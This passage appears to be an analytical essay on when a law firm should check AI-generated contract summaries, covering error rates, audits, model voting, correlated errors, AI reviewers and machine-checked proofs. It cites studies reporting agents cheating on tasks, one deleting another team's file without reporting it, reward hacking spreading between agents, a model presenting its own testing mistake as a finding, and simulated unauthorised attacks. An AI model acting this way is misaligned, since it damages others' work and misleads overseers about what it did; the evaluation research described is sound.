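An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose the 5% average comes from 800 standard leases with a 1% error rate and 200 unusual contracts with a 21% error rate. Checking all 1,000 costs $40,000 and saves about $80,000. Checking only the unusual ones costs $8,000 and saves about $67,000, so the firm's net gain is larger. But it can do this only if it knows which contracts the model is more likely to get wrong.

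In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that users run into a model's weak spots more often than an average suggests. He compares the model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is five metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the person still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

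A model's own statements of confidence can help reviewers find likely errors. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a reviewer would have to inspect. The share fell from 100% when the models stated no confidence to 49% when they cited sources and gave a confidence for each item, and the errors that remained stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. For summaries of real filings, however, which is the task closest to the law firm's, the stated confidence carried almost no information about which claims were correct.

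Overestimating a model does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's equations, assuming a tenth of the true error rate causes almost five times the loss of assuming ten times the true rate. Lijo also ran an experiment in which the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure but the reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no finished brief contained an error. Based on the times stated in the instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. The experiment tested only one AI reviewer, so people may behave differently.

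### Checks that teach or deter

Checking a contract may be worthwhile even if it costs more than it is likely to save on that contract, because the result helps the firm decide whether to check others. Suppose the firm has 1,000 contracts to review and thinks a new model's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Without more information, it should check everything, for an average net gain of $8,000. If it knew the true rate, it would check everything at 5% and nothing at 1%, for an average net gain of $20,000. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to $12,000 to learn the rate, plus whatever the checks used to learn it save by catching errors.

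Buyers can also learn about their partners from how they divide up the work. In 15 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best first move cost more at the time but revealed something useful about a partner. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it every time and Claude Sonnet 5 only once. Yet Sonnet bought the informative test in all seven comparable scenarios that offered one separately. It seems to have accounted for the value of information mainly when it was labelled as a test.

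Other checks are useful because they change how people behave. Suppose a vendor promises that a person will review each AI summary, but can save $5 by skipping the review. The law firm audits 2% of the summaries, detects 80% of the skipped reviews among them, and charges the vendor $500 for each one it finds. The vendor then pays an average penalty of $8 for each review it skips, which is more than the $5 it saves, so it does better to keep its promise. The audits cost the firm 80 cents per summary. If the audits work, they find no skipped reviews. A firm that judged them only by what they caught would cancel them, and the vendor would again have a reason to skip reviews.

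## Paying for a better model instead of checking

A law firm that finds its lawyers' checks expensive could spend the money on a better model instead. The $40 it pays for one check would more than cover an average benchmark task on Claude Fable 5.2, the top model in Artificial Analysis' index. The argument for switching is that the same budget buys a better model than it did a year ago, and better models make fewer mistakes, so each check is worth less.

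Suppose the firm now uses Muse Ember at 14 cents a summary, and 5% of the summaries are wrong. With the same $40 check and $2,000 loss as before, each contract costs the firm about $60 on average. Using Fable 5.2 without a check would cost $26.54 per contract plus $2,000 times its error rate. That is cheaper if Fable's error rate on these contracts, which price lists don't include, is below about 1.7%.

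The point about budgets is mostly sound. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research by Epoch AI which found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. But a firm that already buys the best model cannot upgrade until a developer releases a better one, and the best model has tended to cost more to run each year. The last step follows from the checking rule, as long as the loss, the detection rate and the checking cost stay the same. Most of the doubt is about whether those three things do stay the same, and whether better models are more reliable.

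### A seller who chooses both

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which sellers buy answers from AI models and resell them. Each seller picks a model and a price, then decides how much effort to put into checking the answers. Customers cannot see that effort, but they leave for good if an answer turns out to be wrong.

In their numerical example, checking works as follows:

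error rate after checking = model's error rate × exp(−0.7 × effort)

cost of checking = effort² / 8

The first unit of effort removes about half the errors. The second removes about half the rest but costs three times as much.

The sellers can pay 0.05 for a model that gets 20% of answers wrong, or 0.30 for one that gets 13% wrong. Low-stakes customers gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a wrong one, while high-stakes customers gain 3 and lose 10. Both groups get the same contract. When fewer than about 26% of customers are high-stakes, sellers do best with the cheaper model and make up for its extra errors with more checking. Above that share, they pay for the more accurate model.

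If customers never came back, sellers would not check, because nobody could see or reward the effort. Repeat business changes this only if the price includes a markup large enough to make the customer worth keeping. A more accurate model weakens the incentive to check, because an unchecked answer is more likely to be right and a seller who skips the check is less likely to lose the customer. In the equations, one unit of effort requires a markup of about 1.5 times the cost of checking if the seller uses the less accurate model, and 1.8 times if the seller uses the more accurate one. At the point where sellers switch models, effort drops from about 1.4 units to about 1. Better models may therefore make it harder to trust a vendor's promise to check.

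### The same choice in a single purchase

A simplified version, which is not in the paper, separates the effect of the model from the effect of reputation. One high-stakes buyer makes a single purchase and does the checking personally, so there is no seller to distrust and no markup. A wrong answer costs this buyer 13, because the buyer misses a gain of 3 and suffers a loss of 10. The buyer wants to minimise

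total cost = fee + effort² / 8 + 13 × model's error rate × exp(−0.7 × effort)

The best effort is the point at which a little more checking costs exactly as much as it saves:

effort / 4 = 0.7 × 13 × model's error rate × exp(−0.7 × effort)

| | Riskier model | Cleaner model |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Error rate before checking | 20% | 13% |
| Best checking effort | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| Spending on checks | 0.46 | 0.31 |
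| Error rate after checking | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Total cost with checks | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Total cost without checks | 2.65 | 1.99 |

The cleaner model makes 35% fewer errors, but the buyer reduces effort by only 18% and spending on checks by 32%, giving up just the last and least productive part of the check. Buying the cleaner model and checking a little less is the best choice here, by a small margin. Buying it and not checking at all is a bad choice, because even the riskier model with checks costs far less than the cleaner model without them.

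The fee does not appear in the equation for the best effort, so it affects effort only through the choice of model. A low-stakes buyer, who loses only 2.5 from a wrong answer, stays with the riskier model until the safer one's fee falls below about 0.16, then switches and cuts effort from 0.80 to 0.60.

The buyer never stops checking entirely in this model because the first moments of effort cost almost nothing. Real checks often have a fixed cost. A lawyer, for example, has to open the contract and learn what the deal is about before judging a summary of it. If every check costs an extra 1 unit regardless of length, the riskier model with a check costs 2.19 in total and the cleaner model without one still costs 1.99, so the buyer should choose the cleaner model and stop checking. At a fee of 0.60, the cleaner model would cost 2.29 unchecked, and the buyer would do better to keep the riskier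 model and the checks. A price cut can end checking altogether if it makes a sufficiently accurate model affordable and the fixed cost of checking is high.

### Whether more capable models are more reliable

Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that the more expensive model makes fewer errors. Several groups measured something close to this for real models in autumn 2026, but each measured a different kind of failure.

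The test of factual knowledge on which Ember did poorly is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and allowed models to decline to answer. What they call the hallucination rate is defined on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

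This is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In October and November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Paying for more computation does not necessarily lower the rate. Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

None of these figures is the kind of error rate the checking rule uses. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in the current results, at 8%, and another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest in September, at 1%.

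Ember has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but the published scores suggest that a larger share of Ember's answers were wrong. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Ember got 21% right and guessed wrongly on 17% of the rest, or about 13% of all questions. The two models gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but Fable gave almost four times as many right ones. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 39% of Ember's.

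More capable models have clearly improved on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best had a net score of 13. Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong in September 2026. Fable 5.2 got half that share wrong in November, even though Artificial Analysis had removed easy questions in between. But the test measures what models remember. The law firm gives the model the contract to read, so the model's error rate on that work could be much lower or simply different.

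Agents can also cheat by passing the test of success without doing the job properly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

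Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models, which are usually cheap to run, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, but xAI's closed Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Newer versions from the same developer cheated less. Claude Opus, for example, went from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5. These estimates are considerably uncertain, and the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

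A model's cheating rate in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. A buyer who chose a model because it rarely cheated in isolated tests could find that it cheats much more often in a team.

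Epoch AI came closest to measuring whether a buyer could use a model's work without changes. It gave models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements it applies to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work with this score still fails, because someone has to find and fix each fault. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

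*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in its November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82%, much higher than its predecessor, despite a list price a fifth lower. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 65%, although it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The 82% is an average over requirements, so it does not imply an error rate of 18%, and one unmet requirement can be enough to make a document unusable.

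The results allow a limited comparison of price with reliability.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Guessed wrongly when it did not answer correctly | Cheated on tasks | Met Epoch AI's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 59% | 0.8% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | about 57% | 4.1% | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | – | 1.1% | – |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | 17% | – | – |

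Astra and Fable have the same list price, but Astra cheated less and Fable did better office work. Sol costs a quarter as much per token as either and cheated about as rarely as Astra. A higher price is therefore poor evidence of reliability. Choosing a newer model seems to help more, but not always. In simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

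### Better models get harder work

Even if a better model makes fewer errors on any given task, the firm may use it for different tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, advises using Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, since it is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks cannot justify Fable 5.2's price, so they built their benchmark from fields where frontier models could matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. Fable is also slow, averaging 45 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, suggests saving it for work such as overnight analysis of documents for a lawsuit.

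Suppose the law firm's old model reviewed only standard leases and got 5% of them wrong. The new model gets only 1% of leases wrong, so the firm also gives it company purchase agreements, where it gets 8% wrong. If half the work is now of each kind, the firm's average error rate is 4.5%, almost what it was before. Errors in purchase agreements are also more expensive. If each one costs $20,000, a check that catches 80% of them saves an average of $1,280 per agreement, compared with $80 per lease under the old model. Even if a purchase agreement takes a lawyer ten times as long to check as a lease, and so costs $400, the check is still well worth doing.

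In this example, the model has improved and checking leases is no longer worthwhile. But a firm that looked only at leases would conclude that checking had become less important just as the firm took on the work that most needs checking. It is unclear how common this is, because Mowshowitz, O'Shei, and Kan and colleagues offer advice and reasoning about where to use expensive models, but no records of the work buyers give those models.

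The loss from an error can also grow with the model's capability. The UK institute warned that the harm from cheating could increase with capability even if the cheating rate stayed the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A more capable model could find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. The institute's counts of cheating are lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

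### Rare errors are easier to miss

The checking rule treats the detection rate as fixed, but people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

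Trained professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, but only 12% when they reviewed the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer.

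Searching an image differs from reading a contract summary, but a field experiment with AI advice had a similar result. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality while they assessed job applicants. Compared with recruiters who had the worse AI, those with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more often. Part of this could be a sensible response to good advice, but their assessments were less accurate. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment likewise checked less when told that errors were rare.

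Suppose a better model cuts the share of the law firm's summaries that contain an error from 5% to 1%, and as a result the share of errors its lawyers catch falls from 80% to 50%. The share of summaries that reach the client with an error then falls from 1% to 0.5%, which is only a halving even though the new model makes one-fifth as many errors. If the lawyers had stayed as alert as before, it would have fallen to 0.2%.

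This strengthens the case for paying for a better model instead of checking, because the average saving from a $40 check drops to $10. But it is a problem for firms that buy the better model, keep the check and assume that the check works as well as it used to. They may promise clients a standard of review that their lawyers no longer provide.

Airports use software to deal with the same problem by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. The firm could likewise plant known mistakes in some summaries, which would keep lawyers alert and show how many errors they catch. But the lawyers would spend some of their time finding planted errors, and the firm would need a reliable way to remove any they missed.

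The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A lawyer can look up an invented case in a few minutes, but needs much longer to catch a summary that is accurate sentence by sentence but misjudges which clause matters. Some buyers may not be able to judge such a summary at all.

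### Routine work below break-even

AI models now do some tasks reliably enough that fully checking their output is no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not to the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

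"Usually" is a fairly low standard, but it is enough here because a bad chart does little harm and is easy to spot. Suppose one chart in ten is wrong, and publishing a bad one costs $100. A $15 designer's review that catches 90% of the bad charts saves an average of $9 per chart, so it is not worth the money. A $1 glance that catches 70% saves an average of $7, so it is worth doing. As the model improves, the designer's review stops being worthwhile first, while the glance remains worthwhile until fewer than about one chart in 70 is wrong.

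The law firm's standard leases are a similar case. At a 1% error rate, a $40 check saves at most $16, and less if the lawyers have become less attentive. The firm can reasonably stop checking those summaries if it has tested the model on enough leases to trust the 1% figure and can keep unusual contracts separate.

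## Repeating the work and automating the check

Unlike summaries of the law firm's standard leases, summaries of many of its other contracts still have error rates above break-even. A lawyer's check costs $40, while a benchmark task on Muse Ember 1.1 costs 8 cents, so the firm could run that model 500 times for the price of one check. It could summarise each contract several times and compare the results, have other models review each summary, or keep generating summaries until one passes a test. People who argue that cheap models make checking less important expect these methods to catch so many errors that a lawyer has little left to find.

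Even if the firm's lawyers stop reading some leases, the firm will be checking more than before. An 8-cent review that catches only half of all $2,000 errors is worth its price at any error rate above 0.008%, or one in 12,500. The firm would therefore have a reason to review even the leases its lawyers no longer read.

The real break-even rate is higher because of false alarms. Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly flags one good summary in ten and a lawyer checks everything it flags. Those unnecessary checks cost an average of almost $4 per summary reviewed, about 50 times as much as the AI review itself, and raise the break-even error rate to about 0.4%. Cutting the price of the AI review from 8 cents to 1 cent would hardly change the break-even rate.

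### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose the firm wants to know whether each contract lets the buyer cancel within a year, and any one model gets 10% of these yes-or-no questions wrong. If the firm asks three models and takes the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two of them do. If their errors are independent:

majority error = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose 5% of the questions defeat every model, perhaps because a later amendment, which the models never receive, changed the answer. Each model still gets 10% wrong overall, so it gets about 5.3% of the remaining questions wrong. If those errors are independent, a majority gets about 0.8% of the remaining questions wrong:

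majority error = 5% + 95% × 0.8% = 5.8%

| Number of models | Majority error if all errors are independent | Majority error if 5% of questions defeat every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding votes can make the error rate as low as the firm likes when errors are independent, but it can't get the rate below 5% with the shared errors.

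The firm could also use the votes to decide which contracts a lawyer reads. Suppose it has 1,000 contracts and lawyers always resolve the models' disagreements correctly. If all errors are independent, the three models would disagree on 270 contracts and give the same wrong answer on one. The lawyers' time and the one error would cost about $12,800. Paying lawyers to check all 1,000 answers from a single model would cost $40,000, and the 20 errors they missed would cost another $40,000.

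If 5% of questions are too hard for every model, the three models disagree on only 142 contracts, so the lawyers' bill falls to about $5,700. But the models agree on a wrong answer for 50 contracts, which costs the firm $100,000. The vote then costs more than having lawyers check everything.

### How often models are wrong together

Models from different companies make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random guesses would have matched 33% of the time. In a second comparison, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers.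 So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement that two independent models of equal accuracy would be expected to show. So a buyer who replaces three weak models with three strong ones will see fewer errors, but the strong models are more likely to make the same ones.

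In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, one of the 2026 follow-ups, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An equal vote also lets weak models outvote strong ones. A buyer could avoid that by using only the best model, but would first have to identify it by testing the models on questions with known answers.

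A majority vote among models of similar ability can be little more accurate than a single model. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models, each about 82% accurate, to decide how bets on real events had turned out. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time.

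Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would carry only as much as 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. But Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings,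 and models may do better on questions with clear answers.

Buying from several developers makes errors less correlated, but it may barely change how often two models accept the same falsehood. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂:

both wrong = e₁ × e₂ + correlation × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

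If two models each had a 10% error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. That figure rises to 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26, the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and between model families when they estimated the models' judgments from their internal activity. In practice, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the internal activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Error rates varied so much between models that choosing an accurate checker mattered more than choosing one from a different family.

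They also describe a cheap way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The checker asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The method misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

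### Questions with many possible wrong answers

Voting works better when wrong answers are unlikely to coincide. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions by one model to each of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The most common answer was right for 36.7% of the problems, and choosing by the model's own scores gave the right answer for 30%. The answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers, which solved each problem separately, was right for 56.7%. No way of choosing could have done better, because the other problems had no correct solution among the 12.

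Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number. The whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer to these problems, but it did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

This seems to conflict with *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. All the models tested also failed on the same 7.9% of coding tasks and 12.7% of science questions that required a written answer. The mathematics failures amount to only 17 problems, and faulty answer keys could account for some of them. Still, a vote among fewer of these models could not have a failure rate below these figures, since removing models cannot reduce the number of problems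 that none of them solves.

Chen counts the questions that no model gets right, while Liu counts those on which every model gives the same wrong answer. If three models give three different wrong answers, the vote fails, but the firm can see that a lawyer should check. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if all the models are wrong, they agree and the firm gets no warning. Contract summaries have both kinds of error. Models that invent a date will probably invent different ones, but they may all misread an ambiguous clause in the same way.

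Choosing models for their diversity helps mainly by making it less likely that most of them agree on a wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable groups chosen without regard to diversity. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 questions, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. On that test, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right majority answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more without a majority, so a person would have had more questions to resolve.

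### Trying again until a checker accepts

Instead of voting, the firm could generate summaries until one passes an automatic check. Suppose a cheap model summarises a difficult agreement correctly in only 5% of attempts, and the checker passes 95% of correct summaries and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 1,000 attempts produce 50 correct summaries and 950 wrong ones, and the checker passes 47.5 of each, so an accepted summary is right only half the time. More attempts produce more accepted summaries, but the proportion that are correct stays the same.

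share of accepted answers that are right = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of attempts that are right, t is the share of right answers the checker passes, and f is the share of wrong answers it passes. If 80% of attempts are right, the same checker makes about 99% of accepted answers right. The formula does not include the price of an attempt. At 8 cents an attempt, the firm spends about 84 cents on the weak model's attempts for each accepted summary. If the price fell tenfold, the firm would pay about 8 cents for each accepted summary, but half of those summaries would still be wrong. For 99% of the weak model's accepted summaries to be right, the checker could pass only about one of every 2,000 wrong summaries.

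In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough, as some researchers hoped. They had models write many solutions to each programming task, then ran more thorough tests on the solutions that passed the standard tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the standard tests but fail the more thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

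Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed. Even if attempts were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that first passes on the fiftieth try is more likely to be a faulty one that the tests missed. The same risk applies to the written scenarios used with StrongDM's agents.

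### AI reviewers and what they miss

The checker is often another AI model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers every question, a second model reviews the answers, and an expensive model replaces those the reviewer rejects. They used mathematics problems and hid the correct answers from the reviewer. On school-level problems, a cheap reviewer accepted between 12% and 55% of the wrong answers. It generally missed a larger share of a more capable model's mistakes, probably because those mistakes were more convincing.

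A stronger reviewer caught more errors but also rejected correct answers. On harder problems, the cheap reviewer accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger one accepted only about 5%. But the stronger one rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about one in seven correct answers. The expensive model then had to redo almost half the work, so most of the saving disappeared.

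The cheap reviewer's verdicts also implied that about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong, while the true figure was between 14% and 32%. The highest figures came after Rajput and colleagues retrained the answering model on corrections to its rejected answers, which made the model worse. They did this only once, so the error rate might change differently in another run, but the gap existed before the retraining. A firm that used an AI reviewer could find such a gap by having lawyers read a random sample of the summaries the reviewer accepted.

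Reviewers also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every reviewer gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen reviewer marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. When the same questions were multiple choice, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

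A model may also spot an error and use the wrong answer anyway. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) asked 12 models to check a proposed answer and, in separate trials, to solve the same problem with that answer shown. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when checking it adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they tended to make the same mistake themselves. It would therefore be safer for the law firm to have ordinary software block any summary the reviewer rejects than to rely on the writing model to act on the reviewer's comments. A second model should also read the contract before it sees the first model's summary.

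### Saving the expensive check for doubtful cases

Cheap reviewers are still useful for deciding where to spend a lawyer's time. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* includes a method for learning which of a cheap checker's scores are safe to act on. The method sends the expensive checker the doubtful cases and a small random sample of the cases where the cheap checker appears confident. Without that sample, the method could keep accepting bad answers without detecting them.

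On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the expensive checker solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.3 checks per puzzle. The selective method solved 43.1% with 2.9 checks, while the cheap checker alone solved 33.6%. The selective method saved fewer expensive checks on hard mathematics problems, where the cheap checker's scores were less informative. It used 2 per problem instead of 2.8, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

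*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to choose between two cheap checkers as the questions get easier or harder. This version sent 15% to 25% of answers to the expensive check and accepted fewer than 20% of the wrong ones. The earlier method, which relies on a single cheap checker, accepted between 26% and 84%. On mathematics problems, the cheap checkers scored even wrong answers above 0.8 out of 1 on average, so the new method also considers how many of the model's other attempts reached the same answer. In two of the four sets of problems, however, the expensive checker was also an AI model, so agreeing with it did not guarantee that an answer was right.

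Selective checking can also save money when agents write software. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each step a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. They compared this with other kinds of checking on 500 repairs to real software. These are the results for one of the two agents they tested, MiniMax-M2.7:

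| Kind of checking | Repairs that worked | Cost compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by a small untrained model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| About 3% of steps, by the small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Three full attempts, with the agent's own model choosing | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Three full attempts, with a perfect judge choosing | 82.2% | 3.00 |

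For the two agents, checking every step cost between 2 and 4 times as much as not checking, while selective checking cost 1.09 and 1.13 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model. The differences in success are too small to be sure that selective checking improves the repairs, but it is much clearer that selective checking costs less than checking every step.

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the judge. In 82.2% of cases, at least one of the three attempts worked, but the agent's own model often failed to choose a working one. A cheaper agent could make more attempts, but they would help the buyer little without a better judge.

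### Proofs that a computer can check

The argument for replacing human checks is most convincing for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check them almost perfectly. The checker passes practically no wrong answers, so an accepted answer is right however bad the model is. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as an exception to their limit on repeated attempts. If a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts at 8 cents each, a proof costs about $800 on average, and a tenfold price cut reduces that to $80 with no loss of reliability.

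Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A person or a model writes out the definitions, the statement to prove and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook points out that a bug in a proof checker would let a false result through only if the mistake in the proof happened to exploit that bug. Cook thinks it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing.

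In November 2026, a proof checked in this way settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person almost 12 working years to read at five seconds a line. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that further computer checks confirmed both the proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

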